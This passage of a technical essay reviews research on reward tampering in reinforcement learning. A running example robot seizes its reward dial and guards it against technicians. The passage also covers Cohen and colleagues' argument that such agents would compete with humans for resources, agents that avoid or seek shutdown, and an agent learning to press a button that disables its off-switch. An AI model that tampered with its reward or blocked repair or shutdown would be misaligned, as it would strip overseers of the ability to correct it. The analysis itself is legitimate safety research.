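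This is close to the robot's situation, except that the technician would be rewriting the robot's software instead of turning the dial. But the result is about an optimal agent that does not learn, because it is assumed to know the true environment from the start, including what would overwrite its code and what would follow. Ring and Orseau call the result a "statement" and support it with an "argument", which they distinguish from a theorem with a proof. They say only that an agent that has to learn its environment should reasonably behave in a similar way, and identically in the limit.

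They also assume that the box can change the reward without changing the other observations, so the agent can still see danger coming. Agents with other goals lose this ability. An agent rewarded for predicting its observations correctly would use the box to make them predictable, and would then no longer see threats. To live longer, it would have to look outside the box, where it would make prediction errors. A robot whose reward depended on its camera image would have a similar problem, since a picture taped over the lens would keep the reward constant and hide the technician.

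Learning can also leave an agent too cautious. Ring and Orseau describe an environment in which one action deletes the survival agent's code for a step. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the action has since become harmless.

### Altering the forecast

Wei Dai objected to the Lebowski idea on the grounds that an AI would defend its hacked reward. His argument has the same structure but is informal. He thought the AI could be sure of protecting the reward only by taking over the universe and leaving no other agents in it, except ones aligned with the AI. He added that an AI without this motivation would not be much of a safeguard, because its builder would probably shut it down and try another design.

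Another participant replied that, instead of taking over the universe, the AI could far more easily alter its own expectations so that it predicted certain survival. Dai answered that it is very easy to build an AI that would not do this, because the AI would judge the alteration by its current expectations.

The robot example shows why this works. Suppose the robot knows it is in the harmful laboratory, where guarding is worth 10 and ignoring the technician is worth 5.5. It could also rewrite its forecasts to predict a return of 10 whatever happens, and then ignore the technician. But it has to make that choice using its present model, which predicts that the technician will cut off the reward half the time regardless of what the robot believes. Rewriting is therefore worth 5.5, the same as ignoring the technician. Turning up the reward dial was different because the present model correctly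 predicted that more reward would arrive.

Dai's answer depends on the robot's model being right about the robot itself. The other participant described an agent that does not know it is part of its environment. It notices that a number in some program rises and falls with its rewards, so it overwrites the number, unknowingly modifying itself. A good planner with this gap in its model could accidentally disable its own forecasts.

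The two largely agreed that an agent that only takes over an outside channel will try to keep control of it. For example, a robot rewarded for the number of blue pixels in its camera image will hold a blue screen in front of the camera and then try to stop anyone from taking the screen away. But the other participant thought that a robot that rewrites its own reward code to always return the same large number would have no reason to worry about the rest of the world. That conclusion seems hasty, because if a technician can restore the code, the robot's future rewards can still fall. Whether this matters to the robot depends on how it scores the future.

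### Which reward function judges the future

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study such differences with causal influence diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Arrows in these diagrams show how the agent's decisions, its rewards and other variables can influence one another. By their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. It can therefore have such a goal only for variables on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards.

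In the robot's diagram, a path runs from "block the door" to "dial setting at the next step" to "reward at the next step". Without this path, the robot would have no incentive to protect the dial. But a path doesn't prove that an incentive exists, because an arrow means only that one variable may influence another. In the harmless laboratory, the path exists, but the robot gains nothing by blocking the door because the dial stays at its maximum either way.

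Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard reinforcement learner may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function, unless that function already gives the maximum reward in every state. Once the robot has turned up the dial, it meets this exception only if nobody will turn the dial back. They also count preventing an update of the reward function as tampering, so if a technician might restore the dial, the robot again has an incentive to tamper.

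Their main example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly pays for rocks. A visit to the user's square corrects the mistake, and the agent can also step on squares that change the payments directly. Three optimal planners behave differently there:

- A standard agent maximizes the reward it will observe. It makes both rocks and diamonds pay, and collects both.
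- An agent that scores future states with its current reward function, and foresees that a changed function would change its later actions, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that scores future states with its current function, but plans as if it would go on following that function, does nothing to avoid or bring about a correction. The user corrects it, and it collects diamonds.

All three agents have an accurate model of how the squares work, so a world model alone does not determine whether an agent protects its reward function. Everitt and colleagues add that ordinary learning algorithms may differ in the same way. Earlier analyses suggest that some variants of SARSA, a temporal-difference method that learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, resemble the agent that avoids the user, and that Q-learning resembles the one that doesn't.

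After a seizure, the agents that use their current function should no longer guard the dial. If that function now returns 1 in every state, every plan gets the same score, including plans in which the technician turns the dial back. A planner whose learned reward model was trained only on pinned reward could also score every plan the same. The standard agent instead scores the restored dial by the reward it would then receive, so it can still lose reward if the dial is turned back. Dai's argument applies to this agent.

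### An agent that has to learn where reward comes from

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts with an agent that does not yet know what its reward depends on. The robot, for example, could hypothesize that its reward comes from sorted parts or that it comes from the signal in the circuit. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards during ordinary work. The robot can refute the first by turning the dial without sorting anything, but no observation can refute the second, because every reward the robot receives arrives as a signal.

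The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen lists and defends in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that the physical reward signal is the goal.
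4. It can test this hypothesis against the intended one at little cost.
5. If theory cannot rule an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at a game, if the game can be won.

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes how an agent that reads its reward through a camera would behave. It would never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever. It could always spend more energy on reducing the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, so it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

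The first assumption explains how the agent could know about threats it has never seen. An agent that forms hypotheses as well as a human would think of a technician with a screwdriver, even if no technician had ever come. The assumption is plausible for a system that has learned about people and machines from a wide range of data. It is much less plausible for a robot that has seen only one room, and the argument is not meant to cover such a robot.

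Critics dispute that advanced agents would pursue reward at all. They argue that training with reward need not produce an agent that tries to obtain reward, and that humans do not seek dopamine at all costs. Cohen replied with the example of an agent that faces one new video game after another and plays each 50 times. To do well, it has to find out what brings reward in each game and then do that, which he considers deliberate pursuit of reward. He also argued that humans are poor evidence here because they have innate drives that no reward taught them. His reply is convincing for agents that must learn from reward as they go, but less so where the task never changes. He concedes that a program that has only ever seen chess boards might well be strongly biased towards the hypothesis that winning is what counts.

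A commenter on the essay could follow the argument up to the point where an agent intervenes in its own reward, but did not see how the same assumptions led to catastrophe. Part of the missing step is that the agent must also expect that someone may undo its intervention, and think that it can prevent this.

Cohen also criticized current-function agents. He argued that an agent with a known reward function does not need to model that function as changeable, so it would not try to change it, but it would try to control the observations that go into the function. Everitt and colleagues offer a remedy for tampering with observations, but according to Cohen it works only in a known environment, which in practice would require a perfect world model written by hand.

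### How survival lowers the estimated risk

Ring and Orseau expected a learning agent to eventually behave like one that knows its environment. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a reason to doubt this when the danger is death.

Many of the environments in AIXI's mixture are semimeasures, which means that the probabilities they give to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

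L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

If the possible observations have a total probability of 0.99, there is a 1% chance that no observation comes, and the agent then takes no further action. For any agent that maximizes expected return, stopping this way is provably equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0.

A risky environment can be paired with a safe twin that makes the same predictions but scales the probabilities up until they add to 1. Each step the agent survives slightly favours the twin. If the true risk is 1% per step, each survived step multiplies the odds in favour of the risky environment by 0.99. After 500 steps, an agent that started with even odds will consider the safe twin about 150 times more probable, though the risk is still 1%. Only death could count against the twin, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that, whatever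 the true risk is, AIXI's estimate of it falls to zero in the long run along the course it actually takes.

Whether an agent's belief in a danger fades depends on whether the agent exposes itself to that danger. In one example, one action is safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its experience would be the same whether or not the cliff was dangerous, and its belief that the cliff is dangerous does not fade. Likewise, a robot that has blocked every technician has no new evidence about what would happen if it let one in. A robot that let several in and came to no harm would see less and less reason to guard, much as false alarms raise a critic's value for the doorway. If technicians are the only danger, time steps without one don't change either robot's belief, because an empty room carries no risk under either hypothesis.

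If good luck has led the robot to underestimate the risk and a repair then turns its dial back, the robot will observe the drop to 0.2 and can correct its model, but it can't make any correction after a shutdown.

Shutdown also behaves oddly when the designer shifts the reward scale. Adding the same constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, since all futures gain or lose the same amount. But death in this framework always counts as 0, wherever the other rewards lie. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death if rewards are non-negative and some other action has a value above zero, and that it seeks death if all rewards are negative. With γ at 0.99, the robot's returns are:

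| Constant added to every reward | Pinned reward | Dial restored to 0.2 | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −80 | 0 |
| −2 | −100 | −180 | 0 |

On the original scale, the robot has reason to prevent both a repair and a shutdown, and more reason to prevent the shutdown. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, it would still guard the dial against repair but would have no reason to prevent a shutdown. If 2 is subtracted, it would look for a way to switch itself off. The effect disappears if the designer explicitly includes a death state in the model and shifts its reward along with the others. Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire, making an agent destroy itself once it is competent enough to do so, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

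### Laplace's rule and the choice of class

How quickly should a run of safe steps reassure an agent? Suppose that interference has the same unknown probability p at every step, and that the agent initially considers every p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n safe steps, its estimate of the risk at the next step is

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is Laplace's rule of succession.

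Suppose γ is 0.99 and interference ends all reward from the next step onwards. The robot receives 1 on the present step either way, so it stands to lose 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99. Ignoring any later risk, an action that removes one step's risk after n safe steps is worth 99/(n + 2). This value falls as safe steps accumulate, from 0.99 after 98 steps to 0.0099 after 9,998.

This calculation treats every step since the seizure as the same kind of case. When a technician comes in, the robot could just as well count only visits by people, or only visits by technicians. In the example below, eight cleaners have come and gone, and no technician has come before.

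| What the robot counts | Safe cases so far | Estimated risk | Worth of removing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps since the seizure | 9,998 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| Visits by anyone | 8 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Visits by technicians | 0 | 0.5 | 49.5 |

All three rows describe the same robot with the same history, but the value of protection differs across them by a factor of 5,000. Laplace's rule applies within a class and doesn't determine which class to use. If technician visits form their own class, the estimate stays at 1/2 however many quiet steps pass, because a quiet step adds no visit to that class.

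That 1/2 only reflects an absence of data. A robot that put every new thing in its own class would also give a new chair a 50% chance of ending its reward. To rate the technician as a greater threat than the chair, the robot needs other information, such as that technicians carry tools and that tools turn dials. AIXI avoids picking a class by hand because its mixture includes programs for all of them, but its estimate then depends on the starting weights of those programs, just as the robot's depends on the choice of class.

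Designers can also remove a threat from the agent's model. Cohen considers an agent whose every prediction assumes that nobody will press its off button. It would not try to protect the button, but it could still foresee that someone might unplug it or bomb it. The agent's motivation to guard against each kind of interference depends on whether its model includes that interference and what probability the model assigns to it.

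### When guarding costs nothing

Before the seizure, a robot that stands guard in the doorway gives up some reward because it is not sorting parts. Afterwards it receives 1 per step whatever it does, so guarding no longer reduces its reward. Even a tiny risk to the reward channel can then make guarding the better choice.

With γ at 0.9 again, let ε be the probability that the robot is in the harmful laboratory. Guarding is worth 10 and ignoring is worth 10 − 4.5ε, so guarding is better for any ε above zero. At one in a million, it is better by 0.0000045. Even a lot of reassuring evidence would only shrink this margin, as long as the estimated risk stayed above zero. If guarding reduced the robot's reward by even 0.01, the robot would guard only when ε was above about 0.0022. The agent that Cohen and Hutter describe is restless for the same reason, since an agent whose reward is already at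 its maximum can improve its return only by making a loss less likely.

The conclusion depends on guarding having no risk or other downside. A technician who finds the door blocked may cut the power to the whole room. Let ε′ be the probability of a third laboratory, in which visitors are harmless if the robot ignores them, but half of those it blocks cut off the reward permanently. Guarding is then worth 10 − 4.5ε′, and the robot should guard only if ε is greater than ε′. If the robot has no experience that bears on technicians, both probabilities come from its prior, and the pinned data provide no evidence about which is larger.

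An ideal planner would act on the difference, however small. A trained planner has errors in its model and its value estimates, and if those errors exceed 0.0000045, they will determine whether it guards.

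## Experiments on critics that saw failure and then stopped seeing it

Theory therefore cannot settle what a trained agent will do. Protective motivation is most likely in an agent that has already lost reward to interruptions many times, because it has the failure experience that the robot with the dial lacks. The open questions are whether such an agent learns to prevent the interruptions and, if so, whether it still prevents them long after the last one.

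### Learning to disable an off-switch

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the first point in a simulated warehouse, a small grid of cells. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 when it reaches the goal. Its path runs through a narrow corridor, where one cell has a 50% chance of interrupting it. An interrupted agent stays in that cell, still losing a point per step, until the episode ends at 100 steps. The agent can also take a longer path over a button that turns off the interruption.

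Suppose the direct path takes 10 steps and the button adds 4. An agent that ignores the button scores 40 if it isn't interrupted and −100 if it is, an average of −30. An agent that presses the button scores 36 every time. The designers still wanted the agent to leave the button alone, because the interruptions represent an operator who stops the robot before it collides with a warehouse worker.

Two algorithms were each trained for a million steps with 20 random seeds, and the worst quarter of the runs was discarded. A2C, which has a critic and a separate actor, learned to use the button. Rainbow, a form of deep Q-learning, did not. Both algorithms had experienced interruptions, so experience of failure alone does not explain the difference.

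A2C learns the value of what happens, including the interruptions, so it has a reason to make the detour. Rainbow's estimates depend on how it records an interruption. Suppose the agent chooses to move left, and the off-switch makes it move up instead, into a wall. Leike and colleagues changed Rainbow to update the value of "up", the action that took place. The value of "left" then reflects only the times the agent got through. Q-learning rates a cell by its best action, so the critic rates the corridor as if the off-switch did not exist. If the update had gone to "left", Rainbow would presumably have learned that this action fails half the time, and the button would have been worth pressing.

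Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), had predicted Rainbow's indifference. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its environment, and compare two update rules with different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the maximum being over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next

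If an operator forces the agent to take a bad action, that action lowers Sarsa's target. Q-learning's target still uses the best action available.

In their example, the discount factor γ is 0.5, and the agent can stay in one state for a reward of 0.9 per step or move to a second state and get 1 per step. In the second state, an operator forces it at least half the time to take an action that gives no reward. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. With them, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning learns to move. A small change to Sarsa's code removes this bias by having the update draw the next action, a′, from the agent's own policy, even if the operator has forced a different action.

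Sarsa's response in this example is avoidance, whereas pressing the button in the warehouse is defence.

Orseau and Armstrong's result does not carry over to the robot with the dial, because a technician who turns the dial back does not override the robot's action. The dial lowers the reward r, which is part of both targets, so neither rule filters out the loss. After enough repairs, a Q-learning robot that had tried both guarding and ignoring should therefore value guarding more, even if it would be indifferent to an off-switch like the one in the warehouse. The proofs also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action infinitely often, and a permanent cut-off violates this assumption.

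What an agent learns from failure can also be very specific. In another of the gridworlds, the agents learned to cross a lake of lava by a bridge and were then tested with the bridge moved by one cell. The average return was −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C, and some agents ran straight at the lava. The agents had presumably fallen into it many times during training, but this didn't help them when the bridge moved.

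### Deep Q-networks that return to old mistakes

The linear critic's weight for technicians stayed at −4 no matter how many quiet steps followed, because those steps never updated it. In a deep network, quiet steps can change the estimate for technicians too. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) studied whether deep Q-networks (DQNs), which combine Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer, keep avoiding a catastrophe after learning to avoid it.

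In a task called Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 (far left) and 1 (far right). Each step moves the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward equals the position, but a player who goes past either end falls off and the episode ends. The solution is to move right when the position is below some threshold and left when it is above. A DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always going right and periodically fell off.

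The second task was Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. Here too the DQN never stopped failing, and its rate of catastrophes per step became constant.

Lipton and colleagues attribute the relapses to the agent's success. As its policy improves, the agent meets fewer catastrophes, and their share of the training data shrinks towards zero. The network no longer has to fit them, so its policy can return to the old mistake. A larger penalty for falling does not help, they argue, because it has no effect once the falls have left the replay buffer. A critic with a separate table entry for each state would not have this problem.

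Even an unlimited buffer only slows the process. Suppose an agent records a single failure, never deletes anything, and replays 64 random steps after every new step. Between its one-millionth and ten-millionth steps, it replays 576 million steps, and about 147 of them are the failure.

Of the two tasks, Cart-Pole is closer to a pinned reward. In Adventure Seeker, the reward gives an agent whose network has forgotten the fall a reason to approach the edge, but the robot has no similar reason to approach technicians after a seizure. In Cart-Pole, a leaning pole gives the same reward as an upright one, 1 per step, and only falls can teach the critic to value them differently. With γ at 0.99, a critic that no longer trains on falls can drift towards a value of 100 for both, as the robot's critic did for everything the robot tried after the seizure. The agent also has to act to prevent the loss,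 since a pole left alone falls over. The relapses in Cart-Pole therefore suggest that an agent can stop preventing a loss even when the reward gives it no incentive to risk one.

However, the number of catastrophes does not prove that forgetting caused them. Deep Q-learning can be unstable for other reasons, and an agent with a badly trained network will also drop the pole. It would be better evidence to compare the network's values for a leaning pole before and after the falls disappear from its data.

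### The fear model

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, is a second network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the algorithm copies the states within that radius into a danger buffer, and puts earlier states from the episode into a safe buffer. It trains the fear model on equal numbers of states from each, so dangerous states remain half of its training data however rare they become. The output F(s′) then lowers the Q-learning target:

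new target = old target − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40 and the reward was at most 1 per step, so a predicted 10% chance of catastrophe carried a penalty of 4, at least four times the reward for any step. With a fear radius of 5, all the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

Cart-Pole needed a radius of 20. With a shorter radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failing runs, the fear model warned only in the last five moves before a catastrophe, too late to save the pole. The more successful runs often had predictions between 0.1 and 0.5, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that these gradual warnings gave the DQN more to learn from. The robot would have the same problem if its critic gave a low value only to the technician's hand on the dial.

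In three Atari games, the researchers counted each lost life as a catastrophe. Agents with a fear model scored higher than ordinary DQNs in all three, but in *Seaquest* they lost lives about as often.

In the comparison most informative about memory, Lipton and colleagues replayed catastrophic states more often, without a fear model, and this did not improve on the ordinary DQN. If the falls had simply become too rare in the training data, we would expect more frequent replay to help. Lipton and colleagues conclude that the agent seems to need the notion of a danger zone. One possible reason is that only the last step before a fall records the loss, so the low value has to spread backwards through bootstrapping, whereas the fear model labels the whole zone as dangerous directly. The paper reports this comparison in a single sentence with no figures, so it gives reason to doubt that replay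 is enough but doesn't prove that replay fails in general.

The fear model also both preserves old failures and adds a penalty to the target, so its success does not show how much the preserved memory contributed by itself. Designers also have to specify which states are catastrophes. If they labelled every loss of the reward signal as one, this safety feature could keep a robot avoiding technicians long after the seizure.

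The penalty would hurt the performance of an agent that can't avoid the danger zone. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lipton and colleagues prove that fear lowers the average reward by at most λε, where ε is the probability that the best policy is in a danger state. The robot can't stop technicians from appearing in the doorway. If a technician is there for one step in a thousand, a λ of 40 could lower the robot's average reward by up to 0.04 per step.

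### Training on successful behaviour alone

After the seizure, the robot's replay buffer gradually fills with records of success. De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2016), in *Improved deep reinforcement learning for robotics through distribution-based experience retention*, studied how such data affect an agent. They used a simulated device in which electromagnets move a steel ball along a track to a target. They trained the agent with DDPG, an algorithm that trains an actor and a critic from a replay buffer. They had found earlier that DDPG fails if all its data come from following one fixed policy without exploration, even if that policy is good.

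In the 2016 experiments, exploration decreased over time and the buffer held only the ten latest episodes. From about episode 1,500, the data became so uniform that performance fell even on the task the agent had practised. Replacing half of the recorded steps with simulated steps from random states and actions prevented this loss. When all the steps were simulated, the agent became worse at its task because too little of the data came from situations it had to handle.

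De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, tracked an agent that had to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. Its buffer held 50 episodes. After 100 episodes, the agent could swing the pendulum up in either direction, though it favoured one. By episode 390, its recent data no longer covered the other direction, and it had lost the ability to swing the pendulum up that way. Its preferred direction then switched a few times in quick succession, and by episode 507 it could no longer balance the pendulum at all.

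Keeping all the data, and replaying steps with large prediction errors more often, largely solved the problem for the pendulum. On the steel ball, the same method did worse than uniform replay of recent data. De Bruin and colleagues think that the ball requires very accurate estimates for the states the agent visits, and that fitting all the old data makes those estimates less accurate. A designer who wants the best performance on the current task may therefore have a good reason to discard old failures.

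These agents forgot useful skills rather than dangers, but a network can forget either when it fits recent data at the expense of older data. The pendulum agent receives less reward when its skill deteriorates, and can learn from that. But with a pinned reward, the robot could lose every skill, including guarding, and still receive 1 per step.

Actions missing from the training data may matter as much as missing states. According to *Sample efficient deep reinforcement learning for control*, actor-critic algorithms are especially sensitive to a lack of variety in the actions they train on. The robot would need that variety to compare guarding the reward channel with ignoring threats to it.

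Successful protection can make a critic's training data less varied. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes this problem for a critic that learns only from a cautious policy's actions. Such a policy may never grasp a bag, for example, so the critic gets little or no data on what happens when a robot drags one across a table. Similarly, if a robot guards its reward channel on every visit, the critic's estimate of the value of ignoring a threat depends on old data and on how training on other states and actions changes the network.

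### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies mostly support the older picture, in which an agent remembers a situation for about as long as it keeps training on data from it. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned perpendicular parking, then switched to diagonal parking after 500,000 steps. SAC, which had a replay buffer of a million steps, kept its old skill while the buffer held enough of the old data, and lost the skill as new data replaced the old. PPO, which trains only on fresh data, and Drama, which learns a world model, showed signs of forgetting after the switch. The results are averages over only five runs, or three for Drama, and the study offers the buffer as a possible explanation.

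If the robot had a buffer of this size and seized its channel at the same point, the last failures from ordinary work would leave the buffer a million steps later. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found that small buffers made forgetting in Q-learning severe and erratic. Larger buffers reduced forgetting, but the agents performed best with buffers of intermediate size.

Designers of safety methods now often store failures deliberately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) keeps steps that led to safety violations in a separate buffer, because the designers expect a safety predictor to forget them as violations become rare. The danger buffer of 2018 had much the same rationale. *Learning From Failures* (2026) uses a memory of past failures to steer robots away from similar states. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained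 Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) found that critics trained to predict safety costs tend to underestimate them. Its method stores unsafe states and adds a cost to states that resemble them, which substantially reduced violations in experiments. The last two methods show that stored failures can be useful during training, but their agents keep encountering new dangers, so the results do not show how long a memory would last if no new dangers appeared.

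*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) revises the older picture. It examines agents that learn a world model, never delete old data, and move from one task to the next. Their predictions, reward estimates and value estimates for the old tasks stayed accurate, but their actors lost the old behaviour. Such an agent could still have protective motivation, since its estimates would favour guarding the reward channel, and yet let the technician walk past. An experimenter who looked only at its behaviour would conclude that the motivation had disappeared. The result does not contradict Lipton and colleagues, whose DQN has no separate actor and picks actions directly from its estimated values.

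How fast a critic forgets also depends on its network. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025) reduced forgetting in value-based agents by changing only the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. A result from one architecture may therefore not hold for another, even with the same buffer.

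*RL's Razor* (2025) found that, in language models and simulated robots, training on a new task by reinforcement learning erased fewer earlier abilities than supervised training on the same task. Models forgot less when their policies stayed closer to the original. The study measured general abilities, not the memory of rare failures. Its training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same prompt and reinforces those that score above average. If the reward were pinned at its maximum, no attempt would score above average, and training would leave the policy unchanged. A habit of guarding the reward channel from before the seizure would then survive, but only as a habit, because GRPO trains no critic.

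### An agent that may not get a second lesson

The DQNs in Lipton and colleagues' experiments learned from falling, but they later fell again and needed those further falls to keep avoiding the danger. Animals, by contrast, can keep avoiding a danger long after it last harmed them. The DQNs could continue learning because a new episode began after each fall. In a gridworld island where stepping into the water breaks the robot and ends the episode, both Rainbow and A2C learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times.

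The robot can go through the same cycle if a technician turns the dial back and leaves the cabinet unlocked. If the technician locks the cabinet, the robot can no longer use what it learns from the loss, and after a shutdown it learns nothing. For this robot, the time since the last failure may therefore matter more than the total number of failures. If its memory lasts a million steps and technicians come every two million, it will have forgotten the last failure by the time the next technician arrives.

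None of these experiments includes a seized reward channel. In Cart-Pole, the agent earns its constant reward by balancing the pole, so a lapse soon makes the pole fall and produces new failure data. With a pinned reward, a robot that has forgotten how to guard the channel receives the same rewards as one that remembers, until someone comes and threatens the channel. The experiments on forgotten catastrophes and lost skills also lack the sudden jump in reward that occurs at the seizure. That jump could shift the critic's estimates for technicians before any old data leave the buffer.

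To test this directly, an experimenter would let technicians cut off the reward during ordinary work, then give the robot access to the dial and keep everyone out for periods of different lengths. After each period, the experimenter would show the network a technician in the doorway and compare its values for guarding and ignoring, without adding the test to its training data. If the values still differed after the old failures had left the buffer, the network's weights would have retained what it learned from them.

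## Experiments on critics that never saw failure

A robot that has lost reward to technicians may retain traces of those losses in its weights, even after the failures have left its buffer. But another robot may never have lost reward to a technician, before or after the seizure. To find out how that second robot's critic would value a threat, an experimenter needs training data in which reward never falls.

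The nearest existing test is in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where Li, Misra and colleagues trained agents on recorded data after replacing every reward with zero. A constant zero, like the robot's constant 1, contains no example of the reward dropping. Zero is the stricter test, because a reward of 1 per step gives episodes that end early a lower total. Many of the agents still learned to avoid falling over.

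### Hoppers trained without a reward

The hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward as fast as it can. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if the hopper sinks too low, tilts too far or moves a joint too fast. The true reward is higher when the hopper stays up and moves forward faster, with a small deduction for effort. Li and colleagues kept the recorded states and actions but replaced the rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They also deleted from these altered records every step in which the hopper fell.

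They compared five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are pessimistic by design because, among the critics that fit the data, they favour one that gives the agent's own policy a low value. CQL lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data, and IQL has no explicit pessimism. The decision transformer has no critic and predicts the next action from the preceding steps.

The table shows how many steps the trained hoppers lasted on average. They learned from records of a mediocre hopper that lasted 457 steps. An agent that only imitated these records lasted 541 steps.

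| Algorithm | True reward, falls kept | True reward, falls deleted | All rewards zero, falls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 808 | 840 | 1,000 |
| PSPI | 907 | 834 | 898 |
| CQL | 851 | 504 | 595 |
| IQL | 571 | 446 | 539 |
| Decision transformer | 630 | not tested | 641 |

When every reward was zero, ATAC's hopper almost never fell and scored 94.0 on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 100 is an expert. It scored 84.8 with the true reward and 91.5 with the reversed reward, which penalizes staying up and moving forward. IQL did no better than imitation when the rewards were zero, so a constant reward doesn't produce this behaviour in every offline learner. The decision transformer survived longer than the episodes in its training data without any pessimism, so pessimism can't be the only explanation.

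The true reward also affected the results indirectly, through tuning. For each dataset and type of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of an algorithm's pessimism, kept the one that scored best on the true reward, and then trained ten new agents with it. They did not tune the decision transformer. The zero-reward hoppers therefore had a level of pessimism chosen to suit the real task. After a seizure, nobody would be tuning the robot's critic to help it defend its dial.

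Deleting the falls while keeping the true reward is perhaps an even more relevant test here, because it removes failure experience and changes little else. With records of an expert hopper, CQL's average dropped from 907 steps to 18 and IQL's from 993 to 238, while ATAC and PSPI stayed above 990. Li and colleagues suspect that training without any marked endings made CQL and IQL unstable, so the drop does not prove that they had relied on the falls to learn what was dangerous. But the results for ATAC and PSPI show that an agent can learn to stay upright without any recorded falls.

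When the data came from a hopper that moved at random, deleting the falls even helped. ATAC lasted 79 steps with the falls in the data and 567 without them, although the runs varied widely and used different settings. Li and colleagues' reason for deleting the falls from the altered data suggests an explanation. An agent that tries to stay within its data can do so by falling if the data include falls. If the falls are missing, the agent treats whatever comes next as unknown, and a pessimistic critic may value the unknown even lower than a fall.

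### How pessimism replaces the missing reward

Li and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a grid of 25 squares, in which an agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. In 100 of the 500 episodes in the data, the agent takes the best route and stays at the key until time runs out. In the other 400 it touches lava, and the recording stops there. An agent that imitates the most common action in each state walks into the lava.

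A pessimistic algorithm called PEVI finds the key every time, whether it learns from the true rewards, zeros, random numbers or reversed rewards. It works backwards from the last step and gives each recorded action the value

Q(s, a) = average of [r + V(s′)] − β/√n

Here n is the number of times action a appears in the data for state s at that step of the episode, β sets the strength of the pessimism, and V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state. An action missing from the data gets a floor value, which Li and colleagues set below the worst possible return.

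The recordings that end in lava contain no action taken from the lava square, so that square gets the floor value. Working backwards, PEVI gives a low value to the step that led into the lava and avoids it. The recordings that reach the key last the full 20 steps, and the floor never applies to them. Because the world is deterministic, the floor is enough to produce this result without the β/√n penalty.

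Li and colleagues generalize this in a proposition. Let c(s, a) be 1 if the data lack action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm then approximately solves the problem

maximize the return from the recorded rewards, subject to an expected discounted sum of c of at most 0

The algorithm searches for the highest return it can get while staying within the data support. The proof uses the fact that such an algorithm does nearly as well as possible under every reward function that matches the recorded rewards, regardless of what rewards that function assigns elsewhere. One of these functions heavily penalizes leaving the data. The proposition also requires the data to cover everything an optimal policy would do, which is the coverage condition from the theory of offline learning.

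If every recorded reward is the same, and episodes have a fixed length or never end, all policies that stay within the data get the same return, so only the constraint distinguishes one policy from another. Similarly, a pessimistic critic trained on pinned reward would assign the same value to all familiar actions, but a much higher value to situations where those actions remain possible than to situations where they don't.

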